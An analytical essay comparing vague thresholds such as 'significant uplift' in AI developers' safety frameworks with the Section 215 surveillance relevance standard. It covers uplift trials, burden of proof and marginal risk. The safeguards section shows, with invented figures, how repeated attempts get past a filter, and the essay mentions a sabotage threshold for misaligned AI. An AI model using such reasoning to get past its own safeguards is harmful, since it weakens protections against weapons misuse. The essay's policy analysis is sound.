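# Vague thresholds in AI safety frameworks and the Section 215 relevance standard

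## The two texts and what makes a term elastic

An elastic term is a word or phrase in a rule that allows materially different decisions on the same facts. "Significant", "adequate" and "relevant" are common examples. AI developers use such terms in their safety frameworks, where they promise stronger safeguards once a model gives dangerous actors "significant uplift", meaning a large enough increase in their capabilities over what they could do without it. The US Congress used one in Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) obtain court orders for records "relevant to an authorized investigation". Such terms may give people needed room for judgement where nobody can foresee the facts, but they may also let an organisation interpret its obligations in its own favour.

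Suppose a company tests its model and finds that students with access to it write better plans for growing a bacterium than students with only a search engine. The plans still contain errors, and the study included no lab work. A careful person could report all of these results accurately and conclude either that the model gives significant uplift to someone who wants a biological weapon or that it doesn't.

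The US government faced a real version of this question with telephony metadata, the records of which numbers called which, when and for how long. Only a small number of those calls involve suspects. Government lawyers argued that all the records were relevant because analysts used the whole set to find connections, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) agreed. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, later wrote that the court had authorised collection of "virtually all" the call records of certain US phone providers.

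### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

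In the basic form of an AI safety framework, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold, the developer must have certain protections in place before continuing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal version that draws on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In this version, when an indicator of risk reaches its threshold, an indicator of how well the protections work must reach a matching threshold. If the developer cannot meet that second threshold, it pauses.

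An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came close to this form. It allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model if the model's capabilities were still sufficiently far from the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model needed nothing further. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of security and misuse protections that Anthropic first activated in May 2025. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy also contained a commitment to pause.

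The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July 2026 keeps the thresholds but loosens what follows from them. Anthropic now lists its own plans beside recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. One threshold, which Anthropic labels CB-1, covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for these models. It recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. The elastic word "significantly" therefore appears in both the threshold and the test of the developer's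 response.

Developers could have tied their conditions to something easier to measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the options. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but it is an unreliable guide to how dangerous the model is. A limit on risk itself, stated as a probability and a size of harm, would be the most direct, but nobody can yet estimate these figures reliably for frontier AI. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, though the brief lists how to determine that a model has crossed one as an open question.

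In practice, the company decides. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the periodic Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate. The same officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, usually learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it beforehand when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments eventually. The frameworks remain mostly voluntary, though laws in California and the European Union now refer to them.

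### Section 215 and the court that applied it

Section 215 amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) traces how the wording changed. Before 2001, the FBI could use the act to get business records only from common carriers and from firms providing public accommodation, storage or vehicle rental. It also had to give specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or a foreign power's agent. Section 215 removed the limit on the kinds of firm and let the FBI seek "any tangible things". At first, the FBI had only to specify that it sought them for a permitted type of investigation.

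Congress added the word "relevant" in a further amendment, written in 2005. From then on, under *50 USC 1861*, the FBI had to state facts showing "reasonable grounds to believe" that what it sought was relevant to an authorized investigation. On paper, this standard was stricter than the 2001 text but much looser than the one before 2001. Bulk collection under Section 215, in which the government takes a whole body of records without first selecting those tied to a suspect, began in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2016). The provision expired in March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun.

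The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) consists of 11 federal district judges whom the Chief Justice designates to serve part-time. It considers applications in closed proceedings where the government is the only party. The court points out that judges also hear ordinary search warrant applications from the government alone, to avoid alerting the target, and that its own judges frequently refuse applications or cut them back. Under Section 215, a judge who found that an application met the requirements had to grant it, as requested or in modified form. Whether the government got an order therefore depended heavily on what "relevant" required. The court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013) concerns an FBI application to have phone companies give the National Security Agency call records in bulk every day.

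### Four things the words leave open

Whoever applies either phrase has to settle at least four separate matters before deciding whether a record or a model passes, although each phrase looks like a single test.

| Left open | "Relevant to an authorized investigation" | "Significant uplift" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One record, or the whole database? | One laboratory step, or the whole weapons project? |
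| Comparison | Relevant to one named investigation, or to counterterrorism in general? | More than a person could do with which tools, and which person? |
| Degree | How close a link to a suspect? | How large an increase? |
| Proof | What facts give "reasonable grounds"? | Must tests show the uplift, or rule it out? |

The unit is whatever has to pass the test. If each phone record must be relevant by itself, the FBI can obtain very few, but if the whole database is the unit, a few useful calls can make all of it relevant. McGowan (2014), in *The Relevance of Relevance*, describes the dispute in nearly these terms, with critics insisting that billions of records cannot be relevant when only a negligible portion has any link to terrorism. AI developers also differ on the unit. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, concerns the "end-to-end" project, from designing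 the agent to disseminating it. One of Meta's scenarios, as METR quotes it, is narrower and concerns small groups that can "consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols".

Some developers have stated the baseline against which they measure an increase in risk. In the versions that METR compared, OpenAI measured a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured extra harm against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's current text for CB-2 uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, while its CB-1 threshold has no date. The date matters because models improve in small steps, which add up when measured against a fixed baseline. Compared with last year's model, almost any new one adds little, so a company that made only that comparison each year could go from a harmless model to a dangerous one without ever finding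 a "significant" increase.

Degree is the part of a term's vagueness that most people notice, because the adjective expresses it. Microsoft's framework separates medium from high risk partly by the difference between "some assistance" and "meaningful uplift", but gives no figure for either. "Relevant" has no modifier like "meaningful", but a record can still be closer to or further from an investigation. A suspect's own call is an easy case, while a call between two strangers, one of whom may someday call a suspect, is harder.

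Proof concerns what the decision-maker must be sure of, and how sure. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In those cases, doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. If the companies had required tests to demonstrate such help, the same results would not have triggered them.

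An invented example shows how much these choices can change the answer. Suppose a weapons project has three steps, and a novice with a search engine succeeds at them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. If the steps are independent, the novice completes the project with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. A new model that makes the middle step certain adds 50 percentage points on that step but only one point over the whole project, from 1% to 2%, which is also a doubling of the risk. If an older model had already raised the middle step to 0.9, the probability of completing the project would have been 1.8%, and the new model would add 0.2 points, an increase of about 11%. All of these figures correctly describe the same model. A trial of the whole project would not settle much, because a few dozen volunteers are far too few to distinguish 1% from 2%. A company that acts only on demonstrated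 uplift would find none in such a trial, and a company that has to rule out uplift could not do so.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and discretion

A term is vague when it has borderline cases that further facts would not settle. Someone can know a man's exact height and still not know whether he counts as "tall". "Significant" is vague in the same way, but vague terms also have clear cases. A model that cannot write a coherent paragraph gives a would-be poisoner no significant uplift, and a model that brings a novice all the way to a working pathogen does give significant uplift. A company that denied either would be mistaken.

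Ambiguity is a different problem, in which a term has two or more distinct meanings and the reader has to choose between them. "The boxes are heavy" can mean that each box is heavy or that the pile is. "The tangible things sought are relevant" can likewise mean that each thing is relevant or that the collection is, and specifying *how* relevant they must be would not settle which. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and that phrase was also ambiguous. It could mean that progress is faster than it used to be, or faster than it would now be without AI tools. If other sources of progress are declining, AI tools could make progress faster than it would otherwise be without making it faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, however much of it was due to AI.

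Other wording creates delegated discretion by leaving a decision to somebody. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as serious as pausing development. Such wording gives outsiders less to dispute than vague wording does. Anthropic's policy classes a model as "highly capable" if "we conclude" that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Critics can dispute that conclusion, but the condition is not met until Anthropic reaches it.

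Surveillance law has its own examples. Anyone who received a Section 215 order had to keep it secret, but could ask a judge to lift that duty. If the Attorney General then certified that disclosure might endanger national security, the judge had to treat the certificate as conclusive unless it was made in bad faith. The FISC has similar discretion. It must appoint an outside adviser when an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds that doing so is "not appropriate".

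### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule. The legislature sets it in advance, so drivers know what it requires and police can check compliance with a radar gun. A duty to drive carefully is a standard, and a judge decides afterwards what it required, based on the facts of the case. The speed limit is too lax in thick fog, where it permits 49 km/h, and too strict on an empty road at noon, where it forbids 55. The duty to drive carefully handles both cases better, but drivers cannot be certain in advance what it requires, and much depends on who the judge is. Under an AI safety framework, the company bound by the framework also judges, for most purposes, whether it has complied.

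Actual texts mix plain rules with elastic terms. Section 215 set a 72-hour limit for the first review of a challenge to an order. It also listed categories of records that were presumed relevant, including those pertaining to a suspected foreign agent under investigation or to a person in contact with one. The list made those cases easy, but records outside it could still qualify under the word "relevant" alone.

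Anthropic's policy has moved from rules towards standards. In the changelog for its October 2024 version, Anthropic explains that it dropped specifics such as a 6× buffer between a model and its next threshold because the science was not mature enough to justify a precise figure. It now regards a fixed list of controls for future models as "overly rigid". Microsoft also defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible, while METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The argument for flexibility is fair, because a test can be out of date within months. But Stelling and colleagues argue that flexibility leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

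Even a numerical threshold leaves room for judgment. For automated research, Anthropic gives the figure of a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which it defines as two years' worth of baseline progress in one. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The figure is exact, but someone at Anthropic still has to choose the measure of progress, estimate the baseline, and judge whether it is "plausible" that automation caused a substantial part of the jump.

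## How "significant uplift" is turned into a finding about a model

To decide whether a model gives "significant uplift", a company has to describe an attack, choose an attacker, and determine what that attacker could do without the model. It then has to test the model, pick the result that would count as significant, and declare whether the model has reached it. The published frameworks specify only some of this.

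### From a threat scenario to a verdict

A threat scenario describes who might cause harm with a model and how. For biology, most developers start from roughly the same scenario. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety, they ask whether a model, compared with other available resources, can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy" biological threats.

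Even the choice between "and" and "or" can affect whether a model meets a threshold. If the phrase is "obtain, produce, or deploy", help with a single stage is enough. Anthropic's wording in May 2025 also used "or", but its current CB-1 threshold concerns help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, so a model that helps with production but not with deployment might fall short of it.

A finding of significant uplift can depend as much on the choice of attacker as on the choice of attack. An expert may gain little from a model that explains textbook methods, while a novice may gain a great deal, or nothing because they cannot tell when the model is wrong. Microsoft's grades depend on both the attacker's skill and the degree of help. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected, the medium grade concerns an expert working on a known threat, the high grade includes a medium-skilled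 person working on the same threat, and the critical grade includes a low-skilled one. Companies cannot recruit terrorists for a study, so volunteers take their place, and someone has to judge how closely a group of students resembles the people in the scenario.

The company also needs a baseline for measuring uplift. A fixed year, such as 2021, ensures that small yearly gains are counted together, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may prove too inflexible in the long term and treats the right baseline as an open question. If many freely available models already give the same help, every new model will show a large uplift over 2021, even though withholding any one of them would protect almost nobody. A fixed year measures the total danger AI has added since then, so finding out how much this company's release would add requires a comparison with what is available today.

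Then the company tests the model. Benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, measure what a model knows. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary resources, then compare their work. A careless test can make a model look safer than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason in writing before it answers (Anthropic, 2026). It thought this was unlikely to have caused a substantial underestimate of the models' abilities.

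A test result means little until someone decides which results would be significant. Suppose a company decides that the risk is acceptable if novices do less than twice as well with the model as without it, and serious if they do at least five times as well (these numbers are invented). The company can clear a model with a ratio of 1.5 and must add safeguards to one with a ratio of 6, but the company's own bounds don't settle what to do about a ratio of 3. To choose the bounds well, it would need to know how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would fail anyway and how much harm a success would do, and nobody has good figures for any of these.

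Most companies also run several tests, whose results may conflict. The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to judge the results together, because no single evaluation is likely to be unequivocal. It concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would be enough. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people therefore make the final judgement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that staff determinations "may be reviewed" with the company's Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording leaves open which determinations get this review.

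### How four companies word the threshold

Anthropic last revised its policy in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that a new version was coming, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still relied on the existing framework. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the table gives the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025.

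| Threshold | What the attacker must do | Attacker | Baseline | Degree of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Create or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and deploy it | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | "significantly help" |
| OpenAI, High | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
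| Google DeepMind | Use scientific protocols in a way that could lead to mass casualties | A "low-resourced actor" | None in the threshold itself | "significantly assist" and "substantial increase" |
| Meta | Carry out complex laboratory protocols or workflows | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Publicly available research and tools | "sufficient" ability to "succeed"; "consistently execute" |

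Google DeepMind uses two vague terms where the others use one. To meet its threshold, a model must "significantly assist" someone with scientific protocols, and this must produce a "substantial increase" in that person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. A model could help greatly in the laboratory without meeting the second condition if the hardest part of an attack is outside the laboratory. Its baseline, a world without generative AI, appears in the later version of the framework that METR compared.

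Meta's scenarios describe a level of ability, while Anthropic and OpenAI describe an increase. Someone could call the doubling in the earlier example, from 1% to 2%, "significant" or "meaningful", but nobody would say that a person who fails 98 times in 100 can "consistently execute" the work. A model that raises the chance from 80% to 90% could meet Meta's description but not the other two, because the novice now succeeds consistently but the model added little.

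OpenAI's wording is also ambiguous because it requires assistance that "enables" novices to create a threat. If this means making possible what was impossible before, a single novice who could have succeeded with the tools of 2021 is a counterexample. If it means making success more likely, the reader still needs to know how much more likely. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, also criticizes the threshold for being unclear about what capability it describes.

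None of the four thresholds specifies how sure the company must be that a model has crossed it. Anthropic comes closest by recommending that developers make a "strong argument," but that standard applies to the safeguards and the remaining risk after a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic promises only to discuss in its Risk Reports whether "we believe" a model has crossed it.

### One trial, two accurate summaries

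In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of how AI models affect novices in this kind of laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

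The researchers' preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, so the group with AI did slightly worse. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

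With so few successes, the trial was very unlikely to find a significant difference. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is more than three times as many as took part. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore only weak evidence against a difference as large as a doubling.

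Hong and colleagues recognised this problem and pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Given the model's assumptions, the ratio has a 95% chance of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 and an 85.5% chance of being above 1. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, which makes it weaker evidence than the measure they had registered, because people who can choose among analyses may settle on one that shows an effect. That is less of a worry here because several alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

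The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. In that task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5% and was statistically significant. But the AI models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

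In the largest trial of its kind, AI produced no significant difference in the main outcome, but the results did not rule out a doubling of the success rate. A company could truthfully report the first finding and a critic the second. The researchers concluded that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with "a modest performance benefit".

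Much of the disagreement comes from the word "significant", which has a technical meaning in statistics. A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but the effect may still be tiny. If 100,000 people in each group attempted a task and 5.3% succeeded with AI against 5.0% without it, the difference would be statistically significant, though few people would call it a large increase. A large effect in a small trial can also fail to be statistically significant. In a safety framework, "significant" has its ordinary meaning of large enough to matter, which a statistical test alone cannot show.

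Whether an increase is large enough to matter depends on the stakes. Suppose ten groups attempt an attack over a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100,000. If a model multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, the expected number rises to 140,000. That is 40,000 more expected deaths from an increase that would seem modest in a study of exam results. These inputs are invented, and the same multiple would matter far less if there were one group instead of ten, or if each group's chance were one in a million instead of 1%.

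The trial also fits some thresholds better than others. Its participants match the novices that Anthropic and OpenAI have in mind, since half came from biological sciences and about a third from other technical fields. The group without AI resembles OpenAI's baseline fairly well. The researchers blocked chatbots on the participants' laptops and on the network, although four people still reported occasional use. The tasks are close to Meta's "complex wet-lab biological protocols" but cover only part of the project in Anthropic's CB-1, which extends to deployment. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

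The result for one task also can't be multiplied to get the result for a project. If three independent steps were each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 2.9 times as likely to succeed (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42). But when Hong and colleagues used their statistical model to estimate completion of all three core tasks, they got 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A company that reported 2.9 would be claiming more than twice the uplift that the researchers estimated.

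### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic (2026) explained version 3.0 of its policy in February, it acknowledged that it had expected its thresholds to be much clearer. Some of its models had evidently come close to a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had crossed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but those results are not enough to argue strongly that the risk is high.

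This happens because the easy tests mostly measure knowledge, which a would-be attacker needs but cannot build a weapon with alone. A model that cannot answer basic questions about biology cannot teach a novice much, so a failed test is good evidence that the model is safe. Passing is weaker evidence of danger, because a novice with access to that knowledge may still lack the manual skill, the equipment or the judgement to notice a bad answer. Hong and colleagues point out that leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, yet novices who used such models did not complete the core tasks more often.

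Laboratory trials measure the obstacles that remain, but they are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive one and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Novices who gain a great deal from an old model will probably gain at least as much from a better one, but a better model might help them even if the old one didn't.

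Anthropic first had to act in this zone in May 2025, when its uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 did not settle whether the model had passed the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Its policy at the time required it to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so the safeguards could become necessary before anyone had established that the model was dangerous.

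For later models, a finding that a model has or hasn't passed CB-1 would now change little, because Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections for known weapons either way. The harder judgements concern other thresholds, including CB-2 for novel weapons, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026 and discusses again in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

In one of those judgements, in February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, then called AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to describe the most pressing risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model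 clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6, so it did part of the work that a positive finding would have required.

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other developers to act. In practice, it writes, "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case". A company can add safeguards to its own model because it is unsure whether the model has reached a threshold, but its uncertainty is a poor argument for asking competitors to do the same.

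### Who has to prove what

Many results fall between clear danger and clear safety, so the verdict often depends on whether a company waits for proof of uplift or has to rule it out. Suppose two companies, one with each burden, regard a doubling of a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task as significant. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for that ratio runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 2. The company that waits for proof would act only if the whole interval lay above 2, so it adds no safeguards. The other company adds them because the interval does not lie entirely below 2. If the cut-off were a tripling, neither would act, because the whole interval lies below 3. A larger trial would narrow the interval and leave fewer cut-offs on which the companies could disagree.

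OpenAI took the more cautious approach with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. A month before its launch in July 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level for biology (Fortune, 2025). At launch, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and activated the matching safeguards, though it acknowledged that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm.

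In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability, the level above High. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met it. By OpenAI's account, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

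The doubt about Astra lasted less than a month, while the doubt about biology has lasted more than a year, probably in large part because cyberattacks are easier to test. A company can have the model itself carry out an attack on computers the company controls. Testing uplift in biology takes a laboratory and months of novices' time. A precautionary finding therefore lasts only a short time for cyberattacks but may be close to permanent for biology.

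Some companies write into the threshold how much proof is needed. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, covers systems for which it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, so nobody has to demonstrate that a system would do so. The CB-1 threshold covers systems "with the ability to" help, but does not specify whether that includes a system that might have the ability.

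A good reason to prefer "cannot rule out" is that it gives a company a reason to run better tests. A company that acts only on proof of danger has an incentive to run fewer and weaker tests, since these will produce fewer alarming results. If it has to rule out danger, weak tests leave more doubt, so it has to pay for more safeguards. It may also be tempted, though, to overstate how reassuring its results are.

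But the cautious burden of proof has drawbacks too. Once models can pass all the easy tests, a company may be unable to rule out uplift for any model, and the verdict will no longer distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The company can also add safeguards for years without saying how much uplift it considers significant. That does little harm while the safeguards are in place, but if the company later wants to remove them, or to claim that a model has not reached the next level, outsiders will have no earlier decision to hold it to.

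How much doubt should be enough to justify safeguards also depends on what they cost. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, L is the loss that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C is their cost, then adding them is worthwhile on average when p × L is greater than C. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of danger is 5% and the preventable loss is $10 billion. The expected loss is then $500 million, which justifies safeguards that cost $100 million but not $1 billion. Anthropic reports that it could implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but warns that this may not be true of higher levels. If costs do rise, a company would have more reason to demand proof before acting, even though a mistake about a more capable model could do more harm.

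## How safeguards are judged adequate

Once a company decides that a model needs safeguards, it has to judge whether the ones it has are adequate, which can depend on how many times someone tries to get past them. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests (an invented figure). It will probably stop a student who asks one reckless question. But if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 500 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993).

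The company also has to decide how long the protection must last, because a filter that nobody can beat at launch may fail a month later if someone posts a way around it online. No safeguard removes all the risk, so the company must decide how much may remain. It must also decide what to compare the release with. Releasing the filtered model is riskier than releasing nothing, but it may add little risk if a rival already offers a similar model with no filter.

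### From required safeguards to a "strong argument"

In May 2025, Anthropic required safeguards that would reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and it partly specified those safeguards. To protect a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft, the ASL-3 standard had to hold against criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It didn't have to hold against state programmes that single out Anthropic, or against about ten private groups with similar resources. A change that month also excluded employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees working on security to meet the standard.

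The test for misuse was looser. Red-teamers had to show that people with "realistic" access and resources were "highly unlikely" to "consistently" get information that "greatly" increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. All four quoted terms are open to interpretation. Anthropic set no pass mark because it thought the right one would depend on how well it monitors use and how fast it can respond to a bypass. This is reasonable, since a filter that lets through one dangerous request in 100 may protect people better than one that lets through one in 1,000, if the first company bans offenders within minutes and the second never checks. But outsiders usually can't see the monitoring, so they can't tell whether it makes up for a weak filter.

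Anthropic has since replaced this requirement with a recommendation to all developers and a narrower plan of its own. The table compares the wording for known chemical and biological weapons.

| | Anthropic's requirement, May 2025 | Recommendation to all developers, July 2026 | Anthropic's own plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against whom? | Misusers with "realistic" resources; most thieves | Individual users and "relatively small teams" | No separate list of attackers |
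| For how long? | Fresh approval at least once a year | Measures that are hard to "reliably, sustainably" bypass | Equal or stronger protection "over time" |
| At what remaining risk? | "Acceptable levels" | Catastrophe not "significantly more likely" | No stated level |
| Compared with what? | "Other available tools" | Not using the model, by implication | Anthropic's earlier protections |
| If it falls short? | Restrict deployment and further training | No binding consequence | Report the change |

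Anthropic plans to keep its filters at least as robust as its first ones, whereas the recommendation concerns the risk of catastrophe. If attackers get better at beating filters of that strength, Anthropic could carry out its whole plan and small teams could still become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to satisfy the recommendation as well, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

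The gap is wider for novel weapons, the subject of CB-2. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models well enough that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers are unlikely to bypass safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It thinks this would probably take security close to RAND Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting the threat early. It could carry out this plan and still leave a model open to theft by attackers it thinks the industry should be able to stop.

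Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it might relax if competitors did less. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. They were critical at first but came to prefer the new text, partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old one. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections.

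The stricter standard can still apply to Anthropic in some cases. Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it. It says it will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a "significant lead", so a rival's progress could end the delay before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

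### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether safeguards are adequate, as well as whether a threshold has been met. The May 2025 policy required them to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they can now usually do so afterwards. Under the older policy, if the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of either official and aim to clarify the text in its next update.

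Other people at the company can object. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust can also request an external review. None of them can veto an ordinary decision.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is all the risk that remains after a company applies its safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk that the company's model adds to what other models already pose. A model can pose very little marginal risk even when the absolute risk is very high.

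Suppose the chance of a biological catastrophe over ten years is 1% without powerful AI models. The first such model raises it to 4%, and each later one adds only 0.1 percentage points, because most people who would misuse a model can already use the first. Five companies with interchangeable models bring the total to 4.4%. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only 0.1 points, although withdrawing all five would lower it by 3.4 points. The five claimed reductions add up to 0.5 points, so no company counts the other 2.9 points.

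Even 0.1 points would mean 1,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill a million people.

Anthropic argues for considering marginal risk because a company that pauses alone could make the world less safe. In the example, the risk would still be 4.3% if the company withdrew its model. By Anthropic's reasoning, the company would also lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a good argument if competitors would behave the same way whatever the company did. But they may release models sooner because the company released one, in which case its decision affects the baseline it uses to justify the release. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but much of the dispute is about whether those risks are unavoidable.

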